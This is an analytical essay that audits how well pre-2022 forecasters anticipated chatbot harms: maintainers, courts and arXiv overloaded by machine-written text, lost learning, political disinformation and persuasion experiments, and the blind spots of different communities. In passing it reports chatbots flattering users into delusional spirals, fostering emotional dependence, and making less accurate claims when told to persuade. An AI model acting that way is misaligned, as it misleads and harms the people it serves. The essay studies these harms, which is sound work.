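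The ethics community earns the grade "listed" for DeepMind's remark that a model can entrench the most common view. That remark is closer to the harm than the concern about outdated social views in the stochastic parrots paper. Adding Arnold and colleagues, who studied how people use computers, to that community would not raise the grade on the narrow reading.

Both the AI-risk community and the sceptics are rated "absent" for this prediction. In the AI-risk community, even Kokotajlo wrote only about opinions converging. Among the sceptics, Marcus and Davis replied to the Stanford report, but they discussed whether a shared model would be reliable enough to build on. They didn't ask what would happen to people's writing if everyone got the same good advice from it.

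## Which other harms were mentioned but not taken seriously?

A chatbot that improves people's writing also lets them produce far more of it, which judges, software maintainers, editors and teachers then have to check, often with little time to spare. By the end of 2021, forecasters had written a line or two about large volumes of machine-written documents and about students handing in a machine's work as their own, but hardly anyone had asked what those students would fail to learn.

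### Ten minutes to write, ninety to check

Suppose a volunteer project invites strangers to report security faults in its software. Without a chatbot, writing a convincing report takes a full day, because the reporter has to read the code and test the fault. Three volunteers then spend half an hour each checking it. With a chatbot, writing the report takes ten minutes, but checking it takes the volunteers just as long.

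| | Without a chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to write one report | 480 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Reports one person can write in an eight-hour day | 1 | 48 |
| Time to check one report | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Time to check that day's reports | 1.5 hours | 72 hours |

In one day, one reporter can now write enough reports to take nine working days to check, even if the reporter is honest and the reports are correct. The effort of writing used to filter reports, since few people would spend a day on one unless they thought they had found something.

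The checking time comes from curl, a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each security report occupied three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours apiece. Only about 5% of the reports in the first half of 2025 described genuine vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team had to check 20 reports to find one genuine vulnerability, which took at least 30 hours of work in total. Some members might have only three hours a week for curl.

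### Invented cases in court

In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers produced copies of them, which also came from ChatGPT. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, is the best-known entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. The database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material, so it misses any made-up material that no judge noticed.

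The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). But new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. By 23 November he had logged 117 for the fourth quarter, a rate that would give about 200 for the full quarter. The recent figures may still rise, because he adds decisions as he finds them. He attributes the decline mainly to better models and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

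His view is reasonable, since 2,334 cases in more than three years is very few for courts in dozens of countries. It is also fairly easy to check whether a cited case exists, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. Checking whether a genuine case supports the argument takes much longer, because somebody has to read it, even with a better chatbot.

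Courts are receiving more machine-written text. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in over a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. This is difficult to measure, and one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, where invented citations had already revealed the use of a chatbot.

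KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* covers the same research. A growing share of machine-drafted complaints doesn't prove that people are filing more lawsuits, because some would have sued anyway with a badly written complaint that might have taken the court longer to understand. The chatbot benefits people who could not have sued without help, but each of their lawsuits is an extra case for the court to hear.

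### False reports, then true ones

In 2025 about a fifth of the security reports sent to curl were what Stenberg called "AI slop". A typical slop report politely described a dangerous function that did not exist and a crash that had never happened. Since 2019 curl had paid more than $90,000 in rewards for 81 genuine discoveries, so money was one motive. But Stenberg thought many of the reporters believed they were helping. His slides for a technical meeting, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), show that curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

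The false reports have since practically disappeared (Stenberg, *ignore the slop*, 2026), but the overload has got worse. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and most were detailed and of high quality (*The pressure*, 2026). Stenberg's wife had told him, for the first time, that she was worried about his working hours. In his weekly update of 24 October, Stenberg described getting about ten new reports a day for several days in a row, which would take 15 hours a day at 90 minutes per report.

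The real figure is probably higher, because better reports take longer to process. Maintainers can close a report once they see that the function it describes doesn't exist, but for a real fault they have to work out how serious it is, when it entered the code and how to fix it, and write a public warning. According to the slides, this takes hours to days per issue. Many of the faults are very unlikely to occur in practice, because AI tools try combinations of options that no real user would choose, but someone still has to check each time.

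Curl responded by requiring people to report faults of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg (2026) announced the rule in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, and it took effect on 26 October 2026. More than 90% of past submissions were below high severity. The disadvantage is that attackers can also read about these faults slightly earlier.

Curl's users have benefited from these reports because each confirmed fault leads to a repair. But the repairs depend on a few overworked people, who can't refuse accurate reports without leaving users at risk. A project that had prepared only by setting up a filter for false reports would now be struggling to handle the accurate ones.

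### Two papers a month

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, relies on volunteers to check submissions. Monthly submissions doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Staff and moderators also received almost 9,000 support tickets that month, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month.

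Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, so moderators had to restrain only the few who went well beyond it. The same limit protected the volunteer project in the example. arXiv had already tried to keep out particular kinds of bad paper. It enforced its rules on review articles and opinion pieces more strictly after AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", in the words of an arXiv press release quoted by 404 Media. CERN Courier (2026) reported in July that authors who left unchecked AI output in a paper, such as references to nonexistent papers, risked a year's suspension. The October limit also applies to careful authors.

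Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the free time of volunteers. Someone with automated experiments may have three sound results in a month, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. This is a real drawback, but to avoid it arXiv would have to check papers less carefully or find many more moderators. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The limit also may not reduce moderators' workload much. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to whoever submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting.

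AI is not the only reason for the growth. The organisers of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, write that much of the increase in their field came before AI tools could contribute much to research. Their figures do show how the number of reviewers can fall behind the number of papers. Peer review relies partly on people who submit papers also reviewing other people's, but about 20% of the papers submitted to the 2026 conference had no author qualified to review. A chatbot can help newcomers produce something that looks like a paper long before they are able to review one.

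The organisers rejected a quarter of those papers without a full review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers whose authors included a reviewer. Some were excellent, so a ban would have been a loss. For 2027 each author may submit one such paper.

### Better homework, worse exams

Teachers set essays on topics such as the causes of the First World War so that pupils will learn by writing them. A pupil who has a chatbot write the essay can miss that learning, even if the school allows this and it doesn't count as cheating.

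Students' use of AI quickly became normal. In a survey of 1,041 British undergraduates that the Higher Education Policy Institute published in February 2025, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Many had used it to explain ideas, and only 18% had put its text directly into their work. In a Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of American law students working at firms in the summer of 2026 used AI on the job, up from 80% the year before. Some law schools, including Berkeley's, now forbid AI for most coursework.

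The clearest evidence of lost learning comes from an experiment in a Turkish high school, which Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics. Some had only their books and notes, some could also use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and the rest had a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer. All then took an exam without a chatbot.

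| Help during practice | Practice marks compared with books only | Exam marks compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked for the answer. They didn't think afterwards that they had learned less, and a teacher who saw only their practice work would have thought they were doing well. The version with hints largely removed the harm, but pupils who used it did no better in the exam than those with books alone, despite their excellent practice marks.

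Kestin, Miller and colleagues did find a benefit in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). They had 194 Harvard physics students learn one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, which the teachers had set up to take them through problems step by step. The students' median gain was more than twice as large with the tutor, and most needed less time. The tests covered only two topics and came immediately after the lessons, so they don't show how much the students remembered later.

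Both experiments suggest that the design of the chatbot matters a great deal. But a student working at home can easily open an ordinary chatbot, which will give the answer faster.

### Forecasters were looking for fraudsters

The best-known early mentions of coursework are about fraud. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper listed fraudulent academic essays as a misuse. DeepMind's survey mentioned exam cheating in one sentence of a passage about scams, and the stochastic parrots paper had a similar example about term papers for sale. None of the three mentions the student who uses a chatbot with permission and then can't solve the problem alone.

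The early remarks on overload also assume an attacker. The 2018 misuse report by Brundage and colleagues described hostile actors flooding information channels with noise. The GPT-3 paper listed the abuse of legal and governmental processes, and noted that the need for people to write good text limited many kinds of misuse. This covers the writing half of the imbalance, but the paper didn't discuss who would have to read the text.

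Weidinger and colleagues came closest. They described how automated submissions had overwhelmed an American government consultation on internet regulation in 2017, and warned that better models could make fake research papers harder to detect. They also cited an experiment in which GPT-2 wrote false reports of security threats that convinced experts. The researchers feared that such reports would draw analysts away from real vulnerabilities. Something close to this happened to curl in 2025, although its maintainers usually weren't fooled and instead lost time finding out that reports were false.

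The survey placed all of this under "malicious uses", but ordinary users produced most of it. Hicks notes that most of the court decisions on invented material involve people representing themselves. These people harm their own cases by citing decisions that don't exist. Researchers who send papers to arXiv mostly want to publish, and the Turkish pupils were using a tool the experimenters had given them.

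*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of public chatbot failures, similarly attributed 15% of the incidents it examined to intentional abuse and 76% to flaws in the model. It counted only harm to the organisations running the chatbots, so its figures exclude harm to courts and schools.

The assumption of bad intent affects how people prepare. OpenAI's researchers watched forums where people discussed fraud and disinformation, but a student who wants help with an essay has no reason to visit one. Punishment may deter a lawyer, who has a licence to lose, but it has little effect on a stranger who reports faults to curl in good faith. Stenberg also found that people he banned could open new accounts. A limit on submissions, or a chatbot that gives hints, works whatever the user intends.

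The education chapter of the Stanford report of August 2021 did consider learning itself. It discussed Copilot, a tool based on GPT-3 that writes computer code, and pointed out that such a tool might solve beginners' exercises easily, which could make them less useful for learning. It suggested studying how calculators had affected mathematics lessons. The passage is short and concerns programming, but it explains how the harm could happen and who would be harmed.

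| Harm | AI-risk community | Ethics community | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded checkers | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Cheating on coursework | Listed | Listed | Absent |
| Lost learning | Absent | Explained | Absent |

The label "explained" depends on counting the Stanford chapter with the ethics community, which seems fair because the chapter deals with the effects of a tool already in use. DeepMind's survey could arguably be labelled "explained" on overload too, but the mechanism it describes is deception, and a checker can be overwhelmed without being deceived. The sceptics had the best account of why a chatbot would invent a court case, but they worried about people believing it and didn't mention the work it would create for the clerk who had to look it up.

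## Which forecast harms came later or smaller than expected?

Before 2022, forecasters wrote far more about political disinformation than about overworked maintainers or lonely teenagers. This left researchers less time to study other harms. OpenAI's outside partners in 2019, for instance, studied disinformation but not the effects of long conversations. That was a sensible choice if disinformation was going to be the greater harm, so anyone auditing the forecasts has to check whether it turned out to be.

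### Cheap text, more propaganda, changed minds

The argument was that language models would make persuasive text cheap, so propagandists would produce more of it, and people who read it would change their opinions. Brundage and colleagues reasoned this way about propaganda in 2018, as they did about fraud. Bender and colleagues described extremists filling a message board with GPT-3's posts, and Weidinger and colleagues listed cheaper disinformation among the risks they anticipated.

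A later review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), explains why cost might matter so much. Existing influence campaigns could become more ambitious, new groups could start their own, and firms could sell propaganda as a service. Repetition alone can also make a claim more believable. But the review also suggests that models might change very little, because their messages may be no more persuasive than the best ones people already write, and the effects may cancel out if both sides of an argument use them.

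Kokotajlo's 2021 story was the most specific forecast. In it, AI propaganda increases enormously between 2024 and 2026, partisan chatbots help trap people in filter bubbles, and AI makes censorship easier. By 2026, Western liberals and conservatives use separate websites and software. A year earlier, in *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) was more cautious. He expected slow progress and improving defences, so he thought the public would become somewhat but not massively worse at working out what was true.

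Because the 2021 story has dates, its forecast of propaganda counts as "weighted". No forecast of delusional spirals, emotional dependence or homogenised writing received that grade. The forecasts by Brundage, Bender, Weidinger and their colleagues count as "explained". Collier recalls that even relative sceptics were worried about misinformation, but there is less evidence of this from before the cutoff. Zador and LeCun left misinformation off their 2019 list of real risks, and Marcus's ranking of it above bad medical advice dates from 2023.

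### The first "AI election"

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says that many people expected the American presidential election of 2024 to be the "first AI election". Experts had warned of invented evidence of electoral fraud and a flood of deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of people doing or saying things they never did. Some deepfakes did appear, including a robocall in January 2024 that imitated President Biden's voice and urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in their primary.

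Later studies found much less AI election misinformation than forecast. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year's elections around the world and found no intention to deceive in 39 of them. They estimated that making a fake similar to any of the deceptive ones without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. That figure leaves out anything the fact-checkers didn't recognise as machine-made, which is a serious gap for text.

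Experts told the fact-checking site PolitiFact in December 2024 that safeguards and new laws were partly responsible. Meta had required political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, TikTok had labelled some AI content automatically, and OpenAI had banned political campaigns from using its services. If these measures worked, the warnings helped to prevent the harm. But Kapoor and Narayanan's estimates suggest another explanation, that the cost of making fakes had deterred few propagandists.

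### $187 million of advertising

Two years later there was far more AI in American politics. By one count, campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, citing the journalism institute Poynter). This was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, which was therefore at most about $62,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90% of the ads.

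Any count of political ads made with AI depends on somebody noticing the AI. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified such ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and images that looked machine-made. It counted 33 by May and at least 164 by early September, and describes the later figure as an undercount. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, so disclaimers are an unreliable guide. Closer attention may explain part of the growth since 2024, but it could hardly explain a 3,000-fold increase.

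The supply of AI-made political material did increase, but about two years later than in Kokotajlo's story. Forecasters who wrote about language models mostly had covert text in mind, whereas the $187 million went on advertising. Campaigns paid it to show the ads to voters, an expense that remains even when AI makes a video cheaper to produce.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026 was much closer to the original forecast. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles, then tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. That was a success for the propagandists, but it doesn't show how many people read or believed the stories.

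There is also no good evidence that the ads worked. Javaid (2026) points out in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won his Senate race in Texas. Republicans were responsible for most of the ads but suffered heavy losses. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody knows how the races would have gone without the ads, and Talarico might have won by more.

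The ads may even have hurt the campaigns that used them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* refers to growing evidence that such ads can backfire, partly because Americans distrust AI. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports on a meeting of researchers held days before the vote, still treats the technology's effectiveness as a fundamental open question.

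### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

Researchers can measure persuasion better in experiments than in elections, because in an experiment they decide at random who receives the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

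Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This result counts against the early forecasts, since Brundage and colleagues had expected much of the danger to come from cheap messages written for one particular victim. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The same instruction made the most persuasive models less accurate. In one test, 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions.

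Chatbots can now outdo skilled people at persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The chatbots moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. The chatbots wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a chatbot to human reply length and speed, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

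In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, between five and ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their own names and email addresses. Talking to the chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was mostly among people who already supported the cause. A chatbot could therefore help a campaign by getting its supporters to act, and an opinion survey would not detect this.

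### The step the argument left out

Propaganda can change people's opinions only if they pay attention to it. The forecasters' argument left out this step, and the forecast seems to have failed there. The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a paid survey. In the study with debaters, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, far longer than most people would choose to spend discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot.

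If a campaign managed to get 1% of voters to have such a conversation, and their opinions moved as far as the participants' did, the electorate's average opinion would move by 0.13 points that day and be 0.02 points from where it started several months later. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would double those figures, but so would finding another 1% of voters willing to talk among the remaining 99%.

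*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimated in 2025 that a campaign using chatbots would pay $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, including the cost of getting people into the conversation, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Despite the lower cost, the researchers concluded that chatbots probably did not yet pose a substantial threat to democracy, because it was hard to expose enough people to them.

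### "Huge error bars"

In the 2026 interview with Collier, Kokotajlo said of his propaganda forecast, "I think I basically missed this". He thought some of it had happened, but less than he had feared. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander had already listed the propaganda forecast among the few errors in Kokotajlo's essay. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo by then and had no obvious reason to be harsh.

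His forecast of separate internets also failed. Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many left-wing users stayed on it. Kokotajlo thought he had extrapolated from a political trend that didn't last. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to favour the left in their moderation, and he expected them to do so more effectively with AI until conservatives built their own platforms. Instead, many companies stopped, and some moved towards Donald Trump. He usually adds that governments and parties adopted the technology more slowly than he had feared, but he told Collier he was no longer sure.

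Kokotajlo also argued that the effect might be large without anyone knowing. He had "huge error bars" on its size, which could be exactly what he had forecast or close to nothing. People who run networks of fake accounts may know what effect they have, but they don't publish it. Kokotajlo admitted he reads Reddit comments to find out what ordinary people think, although he knows bots could be writing them. A company could also give its chatbot a political bias too slight for outsiders to detect, though he did not think any company was doing so.

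He is right that the measurements are poor. Researchers can count ads with visible AI images much more easily than machine-written comments, and the statistics omit operations that nobody catches. But missing evidence is equally compatible with a negligible effect, so it doesn't support the forecast. The experiments also make a very large hidden effect less likely, since even among people who gave a chatbot their full attention, most of the effect faded within months. The main uncertainty is the effect of repeated conversations. Somebody who discusses politics with a chatbot every week might change far more than somebody who did so once, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

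On the evidence so far, forecasts of political disinformation were wrong about its timing and overstated its visible effects. The error is clearest in Kokotajlo's forecast, because he gave dates. Brundage and colleagues looked only as far as early 2023, and Weidinger and colleagues gave no date, so their warnings are harder to fault.

### People who started the conversation themselves

Collier contrasted politics with AI psychosis, where chatbots clearly had persuaded people. She attributed the difference to how seldom people change their core political beliefs. Allan Brooks, by comparison, had no settled opinion about his mathematical formula before ChatGPT praised it.

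He also talked with the chatbot for 300 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long as the median conversation in the experiment with debaters, and nobody had to pay him to take part or buy an advertisement to reach him. Barnes had foreseen that an assistant might become persuasive just by pleasing its users, but most forecasters expected persuasion to come from campaigns aimed at strangers, who can ignore them. The clearest documented cases came from private conversations that people had sought out.

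## Why did groups that disagreed miss the same things?

Forecasters paid more attention to propaganda than it has so far deserved, and too little to private conversations. The three communities made much the same mistake, which is odd because they disagreed about how capable language models were and how dangerous they might become. The table below gives each community's best grade for five harms. It leaves out cheating on coursework, which matters here mainly because of what students fail to learn.

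The last column is for people outside the three communities. Weizenbaum, Turkle, Scheutz, Microsoft's XiaoIce team, and Arnold and colleagues have already appeared. The only new names are Ranade and colleagues, security researchers whose experiment with false security reports Weidinger and colleagues cited.

| Harm | AI-risk community | Ethics community | Sceptics | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
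| Delusional spirals | Listed | Listed | Absent | Listed (Weizenbaum) |
| Emotional dependence | Explained | Listed | Absent | Explained (Turkle, Scheutz, XiaoIce team) |
| Homogenised writing | Absent | Listed | Absent | Listed (Arnold and colleagues) |
| Overloaded checkers | Listed | Listed | Absent | Listed (Ranade and colleagues) |
| Lost learning | Absent | Explained | Absent | Not graded |

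The last cell has no grade because the audit includes no text by education researchers. No psychiatrist appears in the table either, since Østergaard's warning dates from 2023.

Of the 15 grades for the three communities, seven are "absent", six are "listed", two are "explained" and none is "weighted". Political disinformation was anticipated much better, because the ethics community explained it and Kokotajlo put dates on it. A good explanation of the misses should therefore also account for the attention disinformation received. The sceptics' grades can't help us choose between explanations, because all five are "absent", which is compatible with every explanation.

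### How much attention did conversation get?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) began with a systematic search for general lists of AI risks. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into seven domains. One domain, "human-computer interaction", covers people who trust an AI system too much, come to depend on it or let it make their decisions.

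| Domain | Share of documents that mention it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | 26% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 77% | 19% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | 16% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 67% | 13% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | 7% |
| Misinformation | 47% | 5% |

About half of the documents mention human-computer interaction, but it accounts for only 7% of the risks. Emotional dependence shares a category with other kinds of overreliance, and 33% of documents mention that category. Homogenised culture is a small part of a category about devaluing human effort. None of the 24 categories is specifically about delusions.

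These figures mostly describe attention after the cutoff, because 93% of the documents date from after 2020. Of the seven published by the end of 2021, three mention overreliance and five mention human-computer interaction. The other two are both about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven documents are too few to establish much, but they don't suggest that early lists neglected human-computer interaction more than later ones did.

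In the 2024 version of the repository, 41% of documents mentioned human-computer interaction, according to a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. That share has since risen by 11 percentage points, while the shares of the five most common domains have changed by no more than five. Time reports that incidents of this kind, including cases of ChatGPT psychosis, increased in 2025, while reports of AI misinformation and discrimination fell. More of the people who write risk lists may simply have added the subject after seeing it in the news.

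### Someone or something to blame

Perhaps forecasters assumed that harm must come from a criminal, biased data or a system with the wrong goal. If so, they would have noticed harms with an obvious cause and overlooked those that occur when the product works and the user is satisfied.

Disinformation fits this explanation well, since propagandists are to blame for it. So does the row on overloaded checkers, because both communities that listed the harm expected attackers to cause it. Delusional spirals fit too, because most of Barnes's examples involved an AI that somebody had tuned to win followers. Lost learning does not fit, because the Stanford chapter described a programming tool that did what students asked. Emotional dependence fits only partly, because Barnes blamed companies' commercial motives, but the users in her scenario liked their companions.

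Forecasters did consider unintended harm. Slattery and colleagues found that the documents presented 35% of risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with the rest unclear. Among the entries on unfair discrimination, 78% described an unintended effect. But a chatbot that keeps someone company every evening, unlike a system that discriminates, may not seem to have a fault that somebody can find and fix.

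The researchers also recorded whether a human or an AI system caused each risk. They put 21% of the risks in a third group, for those that arise from interaction between the two or have no clear cause, and noted that the lists contained few explanations of how such interactions cause harm. A delusional spiral such as Brooks's belongs in this group because it grew out of what both he and ChatGPT wrote.

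Forecasters had good reason to worry about criminals. An older version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51% of reported incidents as intentional, and 329 of its 426 misuse incidents involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The true share of intentional incidents may be lower, because journalists can report a scam more easily than a gradual change in somebody's habits.

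The same difficulty affects attempts to learn from real incidents. Le Jeune and colleagues built their collection of chatbot failures because they suspected that lists based on theory missed what actually went wrong. One of their ten categories covers bad guidance to vulnerable people, but none is about dependence or delusion. They included only incidents where all or a large part of the conversation was public, and few people publish months of private messages to a chatbot.

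### One reply at a time

A lonely man tells a chatbot every Friday that he is too tired to see his friends, and it replies that he should rest and that they will understand. The advice is sensible on any one Friday, but after a year of it he may have no friends left.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, describe two ways a test of single replies can miss a harm. Replies that are harmless individually may do damage when repeated, or the harmful behaviour may begin only after several exchanges. They add that most tests assume one standard user, though the same reply may affect a grieving teenager and a bored accountant differently. A test that classifies a reply as friendly also can't show whether the friendliness made anyone dependent.

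If forecasters considered outputs one at a time, they would have missed harms that arise only from many outputs. This fits all five rows. One polished essay or accurate bug report does no damage, and a pupil who looks up one answer loses almost nothing. Barnes and Microsoft's team, who both explained emotional dependence, had also considered use over several months.

Disinformation doesn't fit this explanation well, because a single fake comment also does little harm, yet Weidinger and colleagues thought the biggest danger was that large numbers of them would create a false impression of majority opinion. So forecasters could imagine large volumes of text when a propagandist was behind them, but seldom did so when millions of unconnected users each contributed a little. Their habits of looking for a culprit and judging outputs one at a time probably reinforced each other.

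Developers' tests encouraged the second habit. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), also led by Weidinger, reviewed the safety tests its contributors knew of in October 2023. Most examined what a system produced, and few examined its effects on users or society. Of the 83 tests of how systems represent social groups, 14 covered the link between gender and occupation.

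Groups that disagreed missed the same things partly because developers reuse one another's tests. Researchers introduced a test for biased sentiment in 2019, and OpenAI adapted it for GPT-3. DeepMind then ran it on its Gopher model with more prompts, and Google drew on those prompts to test PaLM 2 for abusive language. Reuse saves work, but if the original test didn't cover effects on the user, the later versions may not either.

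Longer tests existed, but Ibrahim and colleagues write that most of them assumed a malicious user trying to make the model misbehave. Both reviews came after the cutoff, so they show that the habit lasted, but not that it caused the misses of 2021. The older tests that Rauh and colleagues examined suggest that the habit was already common by then.

### Few expected so many users

If forecasters expected only modest use, they should have done worst on harms that need many users and better on those that need only one. This fits the grades for homogenised writing, which are the lowest of the four fully graded harms, and for emotional dependence, which are the highest. It also fits disinformation, because one propagandist can flood a website even if nobody else uses the technology. It fits delusional spirals less well, because they need only one user and yet no community did more than list them.

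Kokotajlo expected mass use, yet his essay has only one sentence about lonely people who believe their chatbot is conscious. Expecting many users was evidently not enough to make a forecaster consider what would happen to them.

How much weight a harm deserves depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose a product harms one user in 10,000 each year. That is 100,000 people if it has a billion users, but only 30 if it has 300,000, and their doctors may never connect the cases. A forecaster who fully understood how the product causes harm but expected the smaller audience would have been right to rank the harm low.

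### Models that nobody had yet tuned to please

Most research on language models in 2021 looked at programs that continued a text, before training on human feedback became standard. This could explain why both groups missed harms that depend on a chatbot's tendency to please its users, such as delusional spirals and emotional dependence. It may also apply to homogenised writing, since Padmakumar and He found a significant effect only with the model OpenAI had trained on feedback. It has less to do with lost learning, because a chatbot can give a pupil the answer to an equation without flattering them.

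This explanation fits the AI-risk community's grades less well. Members of that community had been discussing systems trained on approval since at least 2016, but of the writers considered here, only Barnes and Kokotajlo worked out how such training would affect a chatbot's conversations.

The basic idea was even older. In Isaac Asimov's 1941 story "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear, because it must not harm them and knows that the truth would hurt. Courtiers have flattered rulers for much longer. In 2021, forecasters lacked a product that behaved this way and was good enough to try on themselves. XiaoIce was the nearest thing, but Microsoft had made it for users in China.

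### Evidence in other fields

In each of the four rows where outsiders have a grade, they only match the best of the three communities. If the relevant evidence lay in other disciplines, the outsiders should have higher grades than all three.

But the evidence differed in quality, which the grades don't show. Barnes mostly imagined what companion bots might do, while Turkle and Microsoft's team had observed real users. Anyone who combined their work with what was known about language models could have written a better forecast of emotional dependence than any that appeared.

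Limited access to the best models held back specialists in human-computer interaction, and machine-learning researchers seldom studied people. According to a count cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, only about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, between 2021 and 2023 involved data from human participants.

The specialists may also have spoken up too late. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) mention a criticism that researchers in human-computer interaction tend to engage with policy only once harm is evident. They studied reports by AI committees in 18 American states and found that the committees wrote more about benefits than risks, and usually discussed the risks briefly and vaguely. So several years after ChatGPT's release, much of what researchers knew had still not reached the people drafting policy.

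This explanation fits delusional spirals poorly. Psychiatrists knew a great deal about delusions in 2021, but in the texts considered here, none of them connected that knowledge with chatbots before the cutoff. A forecaster who consulted psychiatrists would have learned who was vulnerable and how a delusion grows, but would still have had to work out the chatbot's role alone.

### Lists without weights

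Most of the early lists didn't indicate which risks mattered most. This explains quite well why the table has six "listed" grades and no "weighted" ones. It can't explain the seven "absent" grades, because harms that weren't on a list couldn't have been ranked.

The later literature has the same weakness on a larger scale. Slattery and colleagues combined 1,725 risks into one list, but they acknowledge that it does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so it gives little help to a reader deciding what to work on. The typical document in the collection covers eight of its 24 categories, and the most thorough covers 20. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maintains the collection, now also surveys experts about which risks will cause the most severe harm.

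But weights help only if they are roughly right. Kokotajlo's dated forecast of propaganda was among his worst, and Barnes ranked persuasion well below alignment failure. Migineishvili and colleagues cite the concern that regulators who assess risks in advance may overlook harms that are hard to quantify. Fraud losses are easier to measure than loneliness or the sameness of many essays, so a weighted list from 2021 might have placed the last two near the bottom.

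### Blind spots of a single community

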